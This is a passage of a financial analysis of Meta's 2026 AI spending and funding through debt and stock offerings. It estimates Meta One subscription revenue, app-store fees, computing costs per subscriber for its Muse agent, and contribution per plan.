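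The fourth quarter will probably be worse. To cover even $49 billion of capital expenditure, cash from operations would have to rise by half from its third-quarter level. Meta usually earns more over the holidays, and it forecast revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, up from $64.6 billion in the third quarter, but such a large rise in cash from operations looks unlikely.

Meta also needs money for lawsuits. Gerut reported that a settlement over young people's safety would cost Meta about $18 billion over ten years, depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. A New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in privacy penalties, and Meta plans to appeal.

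Meta has filled the gap first by borrowing. It raised about $30 billion from long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025 and $25 billion more in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of 2024, it held $77.8 billion in cash and securities and owed $28.8 billion in long-term debt, a difference of $49 billion. By September 30, 2026, it held $82.45 billion and owed $80.92 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026), which reduced the difference to $1.5 billion.

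Meta has also switched from buying back shares to selling new ones. It spent $26 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and then stopped. On October 26, 2026, it began its first sale of new stock since 2013 (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). The company offered $22.5 billion of ordinary Class A shares, along with preferred stock that will later convert into ordinary shares. It soon increased the Class A offering to $25 billion and priced the preferred offering at $12.5 billion (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln*). The $37.5 billion total is slightly more than Meta's third-quarter capital expenditure.

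Some of that cash will arrive later because the Class A shares are part of forward sale agreements, in which a company typically sets the terms now and receives the money when it delivers the shares.

The other $60 billion is less certain. Meta plans to create non-voting Class C shares in January 2027. It could then gradually sell up to $60 billion of them at market prices without diluting Zuckerberg's control. EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026) reported that Meta had not agreed terms for these sales and did not expect to start before the first quarter. The new shares could also be used for acquisitions and employees' pay, according to Xinhua, and Almazora (2026), in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, noted that they would give Zuckerberg a way to cover a possible California wealth tax.

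Meta intends to keep combining these sources. It told investors that it would pay for its plans with operating cash, investment-grade debt, partnerships and equity, according to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026). This solves only a timing problem, because Meta must still pay interest to lenders and rent to landlords, and new shareholders own part of whatever profit the data centers eventually make. The money raised in October lets Meta fail the cash test for a while, but it doesn't make the return test easier to pass.

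### Why investors are uneasy

Investors were worried about Meta's spending before Meta One. In October 2025, Meta's shares plunged after Zuckerberg warned that the company would have to spend even more in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said he wanted to build capacity early in case superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrived soon. If it took longer, Meta would use the computers to improve its existing apps and advertising, which he said could profitably use much more computing than they had. In the worst case, Meta "would just slow building new infrastructure" until it needed the capacity it already had.

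The argument has some force, because Meta's large advertising business can absorb spare computing power, whereas a start-up that built too many data centers would have no other use for them. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon can rent out their data centers through established cloud businesses, while Meta's main business is not selling computing. 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, gave this as a reason the return on Meta's data centers was less certain. Analysts asked repeatedly on the July 2026 earnings call whether Meta would develop a cloud business, and Zuckerberg did not give specific plans.

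Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on October 21, 2026, the day it reported negative free cash flow, as investors focused on revenue growth and the early popularity of its AI tools. Shortly before, Otto had written that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

Zuckerberg's worst case has become harder to carry out since he described it. Li said on the same 2025 call that Meta was preparing sites in stages and using partnerships to keep its options open, and short initial leases like those at Hyperion let Meta leave, at a price. Meta can also still slow down cheaply by postponing buildings it has not started. But it cannot cancel the $454.5 billion of contracts it had signed by September 2026, and it will owe that money however many people subscribe.

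## What subscriptions bring in now

Meta does not publish its subscription revenue, but there are two ways to estimate it. The first removes everything that isn't a subscription from the company's accounts, which leaves at most about $2.4 billion a year for all of Meta's subscriptions, including Meta Verified. The second multiplies the 15 million "subscriptions and trials" that Meta announced in September 2026 by a price. Together with app-store data, this gives roughly $0.5 billion a year for Meta One alone. The two estimates are compatible, but they overlap too little for either to confirm the other.

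### What the $1.29 billion contains

Almost a third of the $1.29 billion that Bloomberg gives as Meta's non-advertising revenue for the first quarter of 2026 came from hardware sales. In its release for that quarter, Meta reported $402 million from Reality Labs, which sells headsets and glasses, and $885 million of other revenue from its apps. The $885 million includes subscriptions.

Those sales don't help pay for data centers, because Reality Labs spends far more than it earns. It had an operating loss of $4.0 billion in the first quarter, or about $10 for every dollar of sales, and lost $12.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

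The table separates the two businesses, in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | Other revenue | Rise from previous quarter | Reality Labs | All non-advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 510 | – | 412 | 922 |
| Second, 2025 | 583 | 73 | 370 | 953 |
| Third, 2025 | 690 | 107 | 470 | 1,160 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 801 | 111 | 955 | 1,756 |
| First, 2026 | 885 | 84 | 402 | 1,287 |
| Second, 2026 | 1,007 | 122 | 431 | 1,438 |
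| Third, 2026 | about 1,098 | about 91 | 443 | about 1,541 |

The first-half figures for both years come from Meta's first-quarter releases and its second-quarter release from July (Meta, 2026). The figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site, and those for the fourth from the software company VectorShift. For the third quarter of 2026, Li gave a rounded figure of $1.1 billion for other revenue, up 59%, according to 东方财富网's translation of the earnings call. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) puts the revenue of all Meta's apps at $64.158 billion. Subtracting $63.06 billion of advertising revenue gives a slightly more exact figure of $1.098 billion.

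Meta's non-advertising revenue fell 27% between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, just before Meta announced the subscriptions. The drop came from hardware sales at Reality Labs, which had its best quarter of 2025 over the holidays and then fell by more than half. Other revenue rose 10% over the same period, so the combined figure is a poor guide to how Meta's revenue outside advertising and hardware is changing.

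Other revenue has more than doubled in six quarters. It was $2.6 billion in 2025 and $3.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At the third quarter's pace, it would bring in about $4.4 billion a year. That is an upper limit on what Meta earns from subscriptions at that pace, since most of this revenue probably comes from something else.

### Taking out WhatsApp

The largest item to remove is WhatsApp paid messaging, the fees that businesses pay to send messages to their customers, such as an airline sending boarding passes. These fees are not Meta One subscriptions, or subscriptions of any kind, but MediaPost makes them sound like subscriptions by describing the first quarter's $885 million as coming from "WhatsApp paid messaging and other app subscriptions".

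Meta's paid messaging passed an annual rate of $2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, MarketBeat reported. This appears to be the latest rate Meta has given. That rate equals $500 million a quarter, which leaves about $300 million of the fourth quarter's $801 million, or $1.2 billion a year, for everything else.

The same subtraction is less exact for the third quarter of 2026 because the messaging figure was three quarters old. Other revenue had grown 37% in the meantime, and the amount left for subscriptions depends on how much of that growth came from WhatsApp.

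| Growth of paid messaging since late 2025 | Its annual rate | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| As fast as other revenue as a whole | $2.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| All the growth in other revenue | $3.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

Subscriptions therefore bring in at most $2.4 billion a year in total. The actual amount is very likely lower, because $2.4 billion would require paid messaging to have stopped growing. In July, Li still named paid messaging, ahead of subscriptions, as a main reason for the growth in other revenue (transcript, Meta 2026). The $1.7 billion in the middle row is a more natural guess, but the accounts don't confirm it.

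Even the right-hand column may include more than subscriptions. Li said that messaging and subscriptions "primarily" drove the growth, so smaller items may have contributed. Meta also started selling developers access to its AI models in the summer of 2026. That income is neither advertising nor hardware, so it presumably counts as other revenue, as do the fees for Muse's paid tiers.

The accounts also suggest that the app plans may not have been an immediate success. Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus began rolling out worldwide on May 27, so Meta could sell them for about five weeks of the second quarter and all of the third. Strong sales should have made other revenue rise faster in the third quarter. Instead, it rose by $91 million, compared with $122 million in the second, and its growth from a year earlier slowed from 73% to 59%. A weak quarter for WhatsApp messaging could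 have hidden some revenue from the plans, but probably not very much.

### Meta Verified before Meta One

Meta had no Meta One customers in the fourth quarter of 2025, so the $1.2 billion a year left after subtracting WhatsApp is also the most Meta Verified could have been bringing in. Earning that much would have taken about 6.7 million accounts paying $14.99 a month, the price in the Instagram app when Meta introduced the service in 2023.

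Early estimates of Meta Verified's income were far lower. Appfigures' *Instagram's Copy of Twitter's Blue Check Raked In More than $15M* (2023) estimated that verification earned Instagram $16.8 million through Apple's App Store between March and June 2023, after Apple's commission. The last three of those months averaged $4.8 million, or about $57 million a year. The estimate leaves out Facebook, Android phones and anyone who paid on the web, and covers only the product's first months, so the full amount was certainly higher. But it would have to be about 20 times as large to reach $1.2 billion.

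Meta Verified may have grown a lot between 2023 and 2025. PPC Land and VectorShift both named it, alongside paid messaging, as a main source of Meta's other revenue in the second half of 2025, which would be odd if it earned only $57 million a year. It was probably bringing in hundreds of millions of dollars a year by then, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate.

Meta Verified's income will become even harder to separate out. Li described Meta One in July as "an evolution of our subscription portfolio", and some of Meta One's income may come from Meta Verified customers who switch to Essential. Meta One's income could therefore grow without increasing Meta's total income.

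### The 15 million subscriptions and trials

Meta One had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials during its phased introduction, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Meta rolls out paid AI subscriptions across its social apps*. Meta announced the number with the full launch on September 15. Because the number includes trials, it isn't a count of paying customers.

The 15 million figure includes customers on trials, but Meta didn't say how many there were, what they were paying, or how many people keep a plan once the trial ends. Based on the announcement, trials could make up a tenth of the total or nine-tenths of it.

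Someone who pays separately for Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus may also count as two subscribers. This doesn't affect revenue, because Meta collects both fees, but it does affect estimates of how many people are willing to pay. Even if every subscription belonged to a different person, 15 million would be only 0.4% of the 3.6 billion people who use Meta's apps each day.

It is also unclear whether Meta counted only current subscriptions or all those ever started, including any since canceled. *Meta's subscription push lifts Instagram in-app purchase revenue 475 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Meta had reached 15 million "to date", which could mean either.

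With those warnings, the multiplication is simple. If all 15 million paid $2.99 a month, the price of the cheapest plan, Meta would earn

15 million × $2.99 × 12 ≈ $0.54 billion a year.

At $7.99, the price of Core, it would earn about $1.44 billion. The next table adds a middle price and shows the effect of fewer people paying.

| Subscriptions that bring in a full fee | At $2.99 | At $3.99 | At $7.99 |
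|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | $0.54 billion | $0.72 billion | $1.44 billion |
| 10 million | $0.36 billion | $0.48 billion | $0.96 billion |
| 5 million | $0.18 billion | $0.24 billion | $0.48 billion |

Neither price is a strict limit, because some professional customers pay much more than $7.99 and many people pay less than $2.99. In India, the cheapest app plan costs ₹79 a month, less than a dollar.

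The two left-hand price columns are more realistic for September. Before the full launch, Meta had rolled out only the three app plans worldwide, while Core, Premium and the professional plans were still in tests or had limited availability. Most of the 15 million must therefore have been for app plans at $2.99 or $3.99, or the local equivalent. That puts Meta One's income at launch between $0.2 billion and $0.7 billion a year. Very little of it was payment for AI, because the app plans include no AI allowance.

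The accounts support a figure well below the highest in the table. Fifteen million subscriptions at $2.99 a month would bring in $135 million in three months. Other revenue rose by only about $91 million between the second quarter and the third, and some of that rise was WhatsApp messaging. The comparison isn't perfect, because a few subscribers were already paying in the second quarter. Still, some of the 15 million must have joined partway through the summer, been on trial or paid less than the full US price.

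### What app-store estimates add

Market research firms' estimates of spending inside apps provide a rough check on both calculations. According to Rojas, estimates from Appfigures and Apptopia show that people spent $1.2 million a day in the Instagram app in the week of September 9, up 475% from an average of $209,000 a day over the previous eight weeks. Spending in the Facebook app rose 143%, to $528,000 a day.

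Together, the two apps were taking in about $1.3 million a day more than before. Rojas multiplied this by 365 to get $475 million a year, near the middle of the $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion range.

The match is encouraging, but one week of a new subscription is a poor basis for a yearly figure, which depends on how many people join later and how long customers stay. People on monthly plans pay when they join and then not again for a month, so the extra money in the first week comes almost entirely from new customers. At $3.99 each, $1.3 million a day is about 2.3 million new payments in a week. If the surge had ended there and all those customers had stayed for a year, Meta would have earned about $110 million from them. To earn $475 million, Meta would need the surge to last a month and all of the roughly 10 million people who joined to stay for a year. It would earn more if people kept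 joining at the same pace after that.

The timing is also slightly odd, since the week of September 9 began before Meta announced the full launch on September 15. Meta may have switched on the new plans in some places first, or many trials may have turned into paid subscriptions that week. In the second case, the jump would be partly a one-time event. Rojas also attributed identical increases to both research firms, although Appfigures compared the week with the previous week and Apptopia compared it with the previous eight weeks. The two estimates may therefore be the same numbers, in which case they don't confirm each other.

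In-app spending is also an inexact measure of subscription revenue. The figures leave out WhatsApp Plus and purchases made on the web, but they probably include some payments unrelated to Meta's subscriptions, such as the badges fans buy to support creators on Instagram. Rojas did not say whether the amounts were before or after the app stores' commission.

The US share of the spending was 32% on Instagram and 39% on Facebook, higher than usual for both apps. Americans seem to have subscribed at a higher rate than other users, or chosen more expensive plans. Well over half of the money still came from other countries.

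Before September, Instagram's $209,000 a day came to about $6.4 million a month, including any Meta Verified subscriptions bought in the app. Appfigures had estimated $6.8 million for June 2023, from Apple devices alone. The two estimates may use different methods, but comparing them shows no evidence that in-app sales of Meta Verified had grown in three years, or that Instagram Plus had earned much over the summer.

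This makes the $1.7 billion estimate from the accounts look high. Before September, Instagram and Facebook together took in about $426,000 a day from in-app purchases, or $155 million a year. For subscriptions to have been earning $1.7 billion, customers would have had to pay for around nine-tenths of them on the web or in WhatsApp. Businesses may well prefer to pay on the web, where Meta could charge less because it owed no commission to an app store. But it is at least as likely that WhatsApp messaging had grown faster than the rate used in the middle row, or that the smaller items in other revenue are larger than they look. Either would mean that subscriptions were earning less than $1.7 billion.

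### Whether the two routes agree

Based on Meta's accounts, all its subscriptions together brought in revenue at an annual rate of at most $2.4 billion in the third quarter. The count of 15 million implies $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion a year for Meta One. These results are consistent, but only loosely, because Meta One revenue three times as large would also be below the $2.4 billion limit.

The estimate from the accounts includes Meta Verified and averages July, August and September, while the one from the count covers only Meta One around the middle of September. A large gap between them could come from Meta Verified's income, growth during the quarter or error, and there is no way to tell which.

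A reasonable estimate is that Meta One alone brings in about $0.5 billion a year as of fall 2026. This is close to both the middle of the subscriber-based range and the app-store estimate, but it could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

The range for all of Meta's subscriptions is wider. A reasonable low estimate is about $630 million a year, the rate of in-app spending on Instagram and Facebook after the September increase. The high estimate is $2.4 billion. Instagram's in-app sales did not grow before September, so a total near $1 billion seems more likely than $2 billion.

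The equipment Meta buys in 2026 will cost it about $25.5 billion a year. The $2.4 billion ceiling on subscription revenue is 9% of that, and Meta One's $0.5 billion is 2%. Both percentages overstate how much of the equipment cost subscriptions could cover, because they count the full fees without subtracting what Meta has to spend to serve its subscribers.

### What the next results could reveal

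The third-quarter accounts include almost nothing from the full launch on September 15, because it covered only the last 16 days of the quarter. Companies normally record subscription revenue over the period the subscription covers. If somebody paid $7.99 for a month of Core on September 20, Meta would record about $2.93 in the third quarter and the rest in the fourth. Even if all 15 million subscriptions had begun on September 15 at the full $7.99, they would have added only $64 million to third-quarter revenue, or 6% of other revenue. At $2.99, they would have added $24 million.

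Other revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, when the bundles with AI had hardly gone on sale. The slowdown is therefore evidence about the app plans over the summer and doesn't show that Meta One has failed.

No new count of subscribers seems to have appeared since the launch, and Rojas was still using the 15 million figure on October 20. In his opening remarks on the earnings call the next day, published by Meta (2026), Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. That figure doesn't count subscribers, because Muse is free for most people and separate from Meta One. If 1% of those 10 million paid $20 a month for Muse Power, they would bring in $24 million a year. Zuckerberg also expected glasses that include Muse to increase the number of paid subscriptions significantly,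 but he didn't say by how much.

The results for the fourth quarter of 2026, due early in 2027, will be the first to include three full months of the whole subscription range. If other revenue kept rising by $98 million a quarter, its average since the start of 2025, it would reach about $1.2 billion in that quarter. The extra in-app spending that Rojas reported would add about $120 million if it lasted, for a total of about $1.3 billion. A result near $1.2 billion would mean that the launch had made little visible difference to Meta's income, or that many trials had ended without a payment.

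A result well above $1.3 billion would be harder to interpret. Businesses may send more WhatsApp messages over the holidays, and Meta will also have a full quarter of income from Muse's paid tiers and more from selling access to its models. Unless Meta gives a new rate for paid messaging or starts reporting subscriptions separately, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the increase came from Meta One.

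## What is left of a monthly fee after costs

An American who buys Meta One Core on an iPhone pays $7.99 a month, of which Apple takes $2.40 and Meta keeps $5.59. Generating images, videos and answers for that customer might cost Meta $1 to $4, which would leave roughly $1.60 to $4.60 for infrastructure. On a $19.99 Premium subscription, Apple takes $6 and the computing might cost $6 to $10, leaving perhaps $4 to $8. Apple's commissions are public, but the computing costs are estimates because Meta doesn't publish what it spends on a subscriber.

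### Tax, app stores and discounts

US prices normally exclude sales tax. Where a state taxes digital subscriptions, the customer pays the tax on top of the $7.99, so it doesn't reduce Meta's revenue. European prices include value-added tax. If a European customer paid the equivalent of $7.99 at a tax rate of 20%, the government would receive $1.33, and $6.66 would be left before any commission.

The law firm FKKS puts Apple's standard US commission on in-app purchases at 30%. The rate drops to 15% once a customer has subscribed for a year, according to iphonewalle's *U.S. Developers Can Now Offer Non-App Store Purchasing Option* (2024). Meta One is less than a year old, so none of its customers qualify for the lower rate yet. In the European Union, Apple (2026) set the rate from October 1 at 26% for a subscriber's first year and 15% afterwards.

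Google charges less from the start. *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play* (Feng, 2026) describes its new terms, which include a 10% service fee on every auto-renewing subscription and another 5% if the customer pays through Google's billing system. The terms took effect on June 30 in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area, and will reach the remaining regions by September 2027. Engadget's *Google ends its 30 percent app store fee* noted that Google had already lowered its cut of subscriptions to 15% in 2021, so the total fee hasn't changed when a customer uses Google's billing.

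The table shows how much Meta keeps each month, before the cost of computing.

| How the customer pays | Taken by the store or payment company | Left from Core | Left from Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, iPhone app, first year | 30% | $5.59 | $13.99 |
| US, iPhone app, later years | 15% | $6.79 | $16.99 |
| US, Google Play billing | 15% | $6.79 | $16.99 |
| US, web link from an iPhone app | About 6% | $7.51 | $18.79 |
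| EU, iPhone app, first year, 20% tax included | 26% | $4.93 | $12.33 |

The 6% for card processing, fraud protection and similar services is an estimate from *Apple App Store alternative payment fees*, by the payment company Neon. Apple currently takes nothing from US purchases made through a link to a website, although an app that offers such a link must also offer Apple's payment system. Meta would keep 34% more money from a Core fee paid through a link than from one paid inside the iPhone app. But the zero rate is temporary, because a court still has to decide what Apple may reasonably charge.

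A web link is much less useful on Android. PPC Land pointed out that Google collects its service fee even when the customer pays on a website through a link, and that the seller's own payment company still charges for processing. With 10% for Google and 6% for processing, Meta would pay 16%, compared with the 15% it pays with Google's billing. In the EU, Apple takes 15% of first-year sales made through a link, so the total including processing would be about 21%, compared with 26% in the app.

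It isn't clear how many people can buy Meta One on the web. One Meta help page lists the web among the places where Core is available, but also says that customers' app stores will bill them. Another says Meta is still working on web sign-up. Both pages date from the limited testing period. In most other countries, according to Neon, Apple still takes 30% and doesn't let apps link to outside payment. Well over half of September's in-app spending came from outside the United States, so the American web discount can't raise Meta's average very much.

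Promotions further reduce average net revenue per subscriber. If the first month were free, a customer who stayed for a year would pay 11 times instead of 12, and this revenue would fall by 8%. Lower local prices, such as those in India, have a larger effect.

### The cost of serving a subscriber

Nearly all of the extra cost of serving a subscriber comes from AI features, and it varies widely. For text, the cost depends mainly on the number of tokens. Long documents add tokens, and so do long conversations, because the model usually has to take account of earlier messages when it answers a new one. Extended reasoning can add thousands of tokens that the user never sees.

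Morgan Stanley estimates that Muse, Meta's personal agent, has an infrastructure cost of about $0.225 per million tokens, according to 董's *用户增速骤降62%，摩根士丹利测算Muse每用户月成本最高130美元*. The bank assumes a one-gigawatt data center with 410,256 Nvidia GB300 chips, each processing 3,500 tokens a second and busy 75% of the time. Such a site would handle about 34,000 trillion tokens a year, at an annual infrastructure cost of $7.63 billion.

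At that rate, someone who asked a chatbot 50 questions a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would cost Meta 68 cents a month. If every answer needed 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost would be $6.75, more than Meta keeps from a Core subscription bought on an iPhone. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they read web pages, check their results and retry what fails. In Morgan Stanley's central case, a Muse user uses 108 million tokens a month, which cost about $24.

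This calculation doesn't apply to video, and Meta has given no cost per clip. The $5.59 from an iPhone customer would pay for 55 clips a month at a hypothetical ten cents each, or 11 at 50 cents. Since images and video are the main AI benefit of both Core and Premium, the cost per clip matters more to Meta One than the price of text.

Because the free limits mainly affect heavy users, subscribers are likely to be expensive to serve, and the average cost of a free user is a poor estimate of theirs. For example, in January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because people used it much more than expected.

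Meta has more protection than OpenAI had, because Core and Premium come with a monthly allowance instead of nearly unlimited use. If a fully used Core allowance cost Meta $4, for example, no customer could cost more than that, and the average cost would be $2 if customers used half their allowance on average. Meta can also change what a plan includes if people use more than it planned for.

Only the computing a subscriber uses beyond what they would have used for free should count against the fee. A person who reached the free limit every evening before subscribing was already costing Meta money, so that much use isn't an extra cost.

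OpenAI's figures are the best guide to the total. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models for paying users, had risen from 52% at the end of 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. Serving paying users therefore took about 30 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from 48 cents. The same shares of Meta's prices would be $2.40 to $3.84 for Core and $6.00 to $9.60 for Premium.

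OpenAI's figure applies only roughly to Meta. It covers business customers as well as individuals, and OpenAI's paying users probably do more work with text and less with video than Meta's will. On the other hand, many people may buy Core for the app features and barely use the AI, whereas a ChatGPT subscription offers little besides AI. A range of $1 to $4 a month for Core and $6 to $10 for Premium allows for some of these differences. If video is both expensive and popular, the true cost could be higher until Meta tightens the allowances.

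Subtracting the full cost of computing from subscription fees and then asking whether the remainder can pay for data centers also risks counting the same servers twice. OpenAI rents most of its computing, and the rent includes the cost of building the data centers. Morgan Stanley's $7.63 billion must include it too, since a gigawatt of electricity for a year would cost only about $0.5 billion at six cents a kilowatt-hour. The test is too strict if Meta's servers would otherwise sit idle, because the extra cost of serving subscribers is then mostly electricity, about 7% of the full amount. A Premium subscriber would then add less than a dollar in computing costs, rather than $6 to $10.

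Meta doesn't seem to have idle servers, though. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) in October, Zuckerberg told investors that the company has "many good uses for this compute", including better recommendations and advertising. A chip making a subscriber's video can't improve an advertiser's results at the same time, so it is safer to deduct the full cost while computing is scarce.

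### Muse and the tenfold efficiency aim

Muse costs Meta more to run than a chatbot because each user needs a virtual machine as well as the model. The virtual machine is a computer simulated in the cloud, where the agent opens a browser and runs programs. Morgan Stanley estimated the total cost at $3 to $130 per user a month, depending on use, with a central case of $37. That case assumes a user runs 20 sessions a day and uses a quarter of the free token allowance. At the bank's rates, about $24 of the $37 goes on tokens and $13 on the virtual machine.

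The bank's analyst, Brian Nowak, considered $37 closer to an upper limit. *发布23天引爆消费级Agent！大摩深度解读“Muse 6大焦点问题* (李) explains that the estimate assumes Meta rents every virtual machine at Amazon's list price, which it would not do. But that assumption affects only the $13 for virtual machines. Even if they were free, the tokens would still cost $24 a month for a user who pays nothing.

About 2.5 million people use Muse on an average day. At $37 a month each, they cost Meta $1.1 billion a year, which it can afford. A billion daily users would cost about $445 billion a year, far more than the $256 billion of revenue that Morgan Stanley expected Meta to earn in 2026. In its summary of the October call, 东方财富网 connected the high cost of computing with Meta not having launched Muse worldwide yet.

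At the costs 董 calculates, the token limits on the paid tiers do very little to protect Meta's margin. Muse Power allows 500 million tokens a week, and Maximum allows 3 billion. A customer who used the full allowance would cost Meta about $488 a month on Power and $2,925 on Maximum, before counting the virtual machine. Hardly anyone will use that much, but if a store takes 15% of the $20 Power fee, the remaining $17 pays for only 76 million tokens a month, or 3.5% of the allowance.

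This understates what Meta gains from a customer who would have used up the free 100 million tokens anyway, because the $17 then only has to cover the additional use. The subscription leaves Meta better off as long as the customer uses less than about 117 million tokens a week. Beyond that, Meta loses money on each further task.

On the October call, Zuckerberg described Muse as "very compute-intensive to run" and said Meta expected to improve its cost efficiency more than tenfold in the next year. His profit forecast for 2027 was fairly modest. He expected the improvement to make Muse profitable once its sources of revenue had grown, but high profits depended on efficiency improving quickly for another few years, which he thought very likely.

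A tenfold improvement would reduce Morgan Stanley's central case from $37 to $3.70 a month. Full use of Power would still cost about $49, and full use of Maximum $293. After a 15% commission, the fee for either plan would cover average use of roughly a third of the allowance, up from 3.5%. Keeping average use within that limit looks achievable.

The aim is consistent with the industry's record. Altman wrote in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI was falling about tenfold every 12 months. Meta also has a method in mind, distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce much of what a large one can do. Zuckerberg said that smaller models matching Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model at the time, would come out soon.

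Bills don't necessarily fall when prices do, because people use more, as Altman pointed out in the same essay. Google reported in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. That total covers all of its products, so it overstates the growth per person, but the number of people using Google certainly didn't rise fiftyfold. At Meta, engagement per person with the Meta AI chatbot more than doubled between April and October 2026. If people gave Muse five times as much work while its efficiency improved tenfold, the cost per user would only halve.

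The cost of serving subscribers may fall the least. According to Zuckerberg, people will pay for Muse when they want extra tokens or the most advanced models. Extra tokens mean more use, and Meta has had the least time to make its newest models cheaper to run. So although the cost of today's tasks could plausibly fall tenfold within a year, the cost of serving a subscriber is much less likely to fall that far. Nowak expected Muse's subscription revenue to remain very limited for quite a long time because Meta was concentrating on attracting users.

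### How cancellations shorten a subscriber's value

Customers who cancel Meta One keep its benefits until the end of the month they have paid for, according to Meta. Someone with a single project can therefore subscribe for a month, use the whole AI allowance and leave. That customer may cost more to serve than one who forgets about the plan and keeps paying for years.

Meta has not published a cancellation rate. If the same share of subscribers leaves every month, the average subscription length in months is one divided by that share, so a 10% monthly rate means an average of ten months. The table shows how a few possible rates would affect a group of new customers.

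| Cancel each month | Average length | Payments per customer in the first year | Still subscribed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | 9.2 | 54% |
| 10% | 10 months | 7.2 | 28% |
| 20% | 5 months | 4.7 | 7% |

American video streaming services have lost around 5% of their subscribers a month in recent years, according to the research firm Antenna. Meta One could easily lose a larger share at first, because many of its early customers started with a trial. Meta tries to prevent accidental losses by charging a backup payment method, if there is one, when a customer's card fails.

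Cancellations also keep the average commission high. Apple's 15% rate applies only after a year, so if 10% of subscribers cancelled each month, nearly three-quarters of new iPhone customers would leave before Meta qualified for it. Meta also pays for the computing people use during free trials, even when they never subscribe.

Total yearly contribution is the contribution per subscriber multiplied by the average number of subscribers over the year, not the number who signed up. If ten million people joined in January and 10% of those remaining left each month, they would make as many payments as about six million people who stayed all year.

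### Advertising from the same person

Meta One subscribers still see ads, so the $5.59 a month from an iPhone customer doesn't have to replace any advertising income. Meta would lose money by removing ads at that price, at least in rich countries. Zuckerberg said on the October call that Muse's American users brought in an average of several hundred dollars a year through Meta's existing apps. Morgan Stanley put the average for Meta's users worldwide at about $70. Core brings in $67 a year after Apple's 30%, so an ad-free version at the same price would roughly match the worldwide average before computing costs but lose a lot of money on Americans.

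Meta's separate ad-free subscription can reduce the company's ad revenue in two ways. Subscribers don't see ads, and they also can't buy ads or boost posts from the subscribed accounts, according to Social Media Today.

The professional plans could still reduce Meta's advertising revenue. A shop that pays $49.99 a month for Advanced, partly for the extra visibility, may then spend less on boosting its posts. If it cut its ad budget by $20, Meta would gain about $30 before costs. Personal plans might have a smaller effect on ad revenue, in either direction. People don't see Instagram's ads while they are making videos with Meta AI, but the videos they post give other people more to watch there.

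### Estimated contribution from each plan

The estimates below use US prices and assume the subscriber pays for all 12 months. The low case is a European iPhone customer in their first year, who uses a lot of AI and whose price includes 20% tax. The high case is an American who uses less AI and whose app store takes 15%. For the app plans, the low case subtracts $1 a year for running costs. For the professional plans, the low case subtracts 50% of the US price for AI, human support and cloud storage, and the high case subtracts 20%. Those percentages are little more than guesses, because Meta has published nothing about these costs.

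| Plan | Yearly price | Net revenue per subscriber | Contribution per subscriber (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Plus | $36 | $22 to $30 | $21 to $30 |
| Instagram Plus or Facebook Plus | $48 | $30 to $41 | $29 to $41 |
| Core | $96 | $59 to $81 | $11 to $69 |
| Premium | $240 | $148 to $204 | $28 to $132 |
| Essential | $180 | $111 to $153 | $21 to $117 |
| Advanced | $600 | $370 to $510 | $70 to $390 |
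| Expert | $1,788 | $1,103 to $1,520 | $210 to $1,160 |
| Max | $5,988 | $3,693 to $5,090 | $700 to $3,890 |

A $3.99 Instagram Plus subscriber may leave Meta more after costs than a $7.99 Core subscriber who uses the AI heavily. Moving customers from app plans to bundles will raise Meta's revenue but could lower the amount left for infrastructure.

Income from some customers would fall outside the range between the low and high cases. A customer in India pays less than the low case assumes, and an American who pays on the web leaves Meta with more than the high case does. If 10% of customers cancelled each month, Core's $11 to $69 per new customer would fall to about $7 to $42 in the first year.

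Morgan Stanley's scenarios are more optimistic than this table. The bank calculated that 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month would add about $3.17 to Meta's earnings per share in 2028. Meta's third-quarter profit and earnings per share imply about 2.57 billion shares, so $3.17 a share is roughly $8.2 billion of profit on $12 billion of fees. Meta would keep 68 cents of every dollar in fees after tax, or about 80 cents before tax if the rate were 15%.

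If Meta kept 80 cents on the dollar after costs, each Premium subscriber would contribute about $192 a year, compared with $132 in the high case. If a store took 15%, Meta could spend only about $1 a month on computing and still keep that much. Meta could reach 80 cents by 2028 if costs keep falling and subscribers don't use much more, or if a large share of them pay on the web. That is too much to expect in 2026, when most customers will probably pay through an app store and Apple takes 30% of their first-year payments.

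## How many people pay for comparable services

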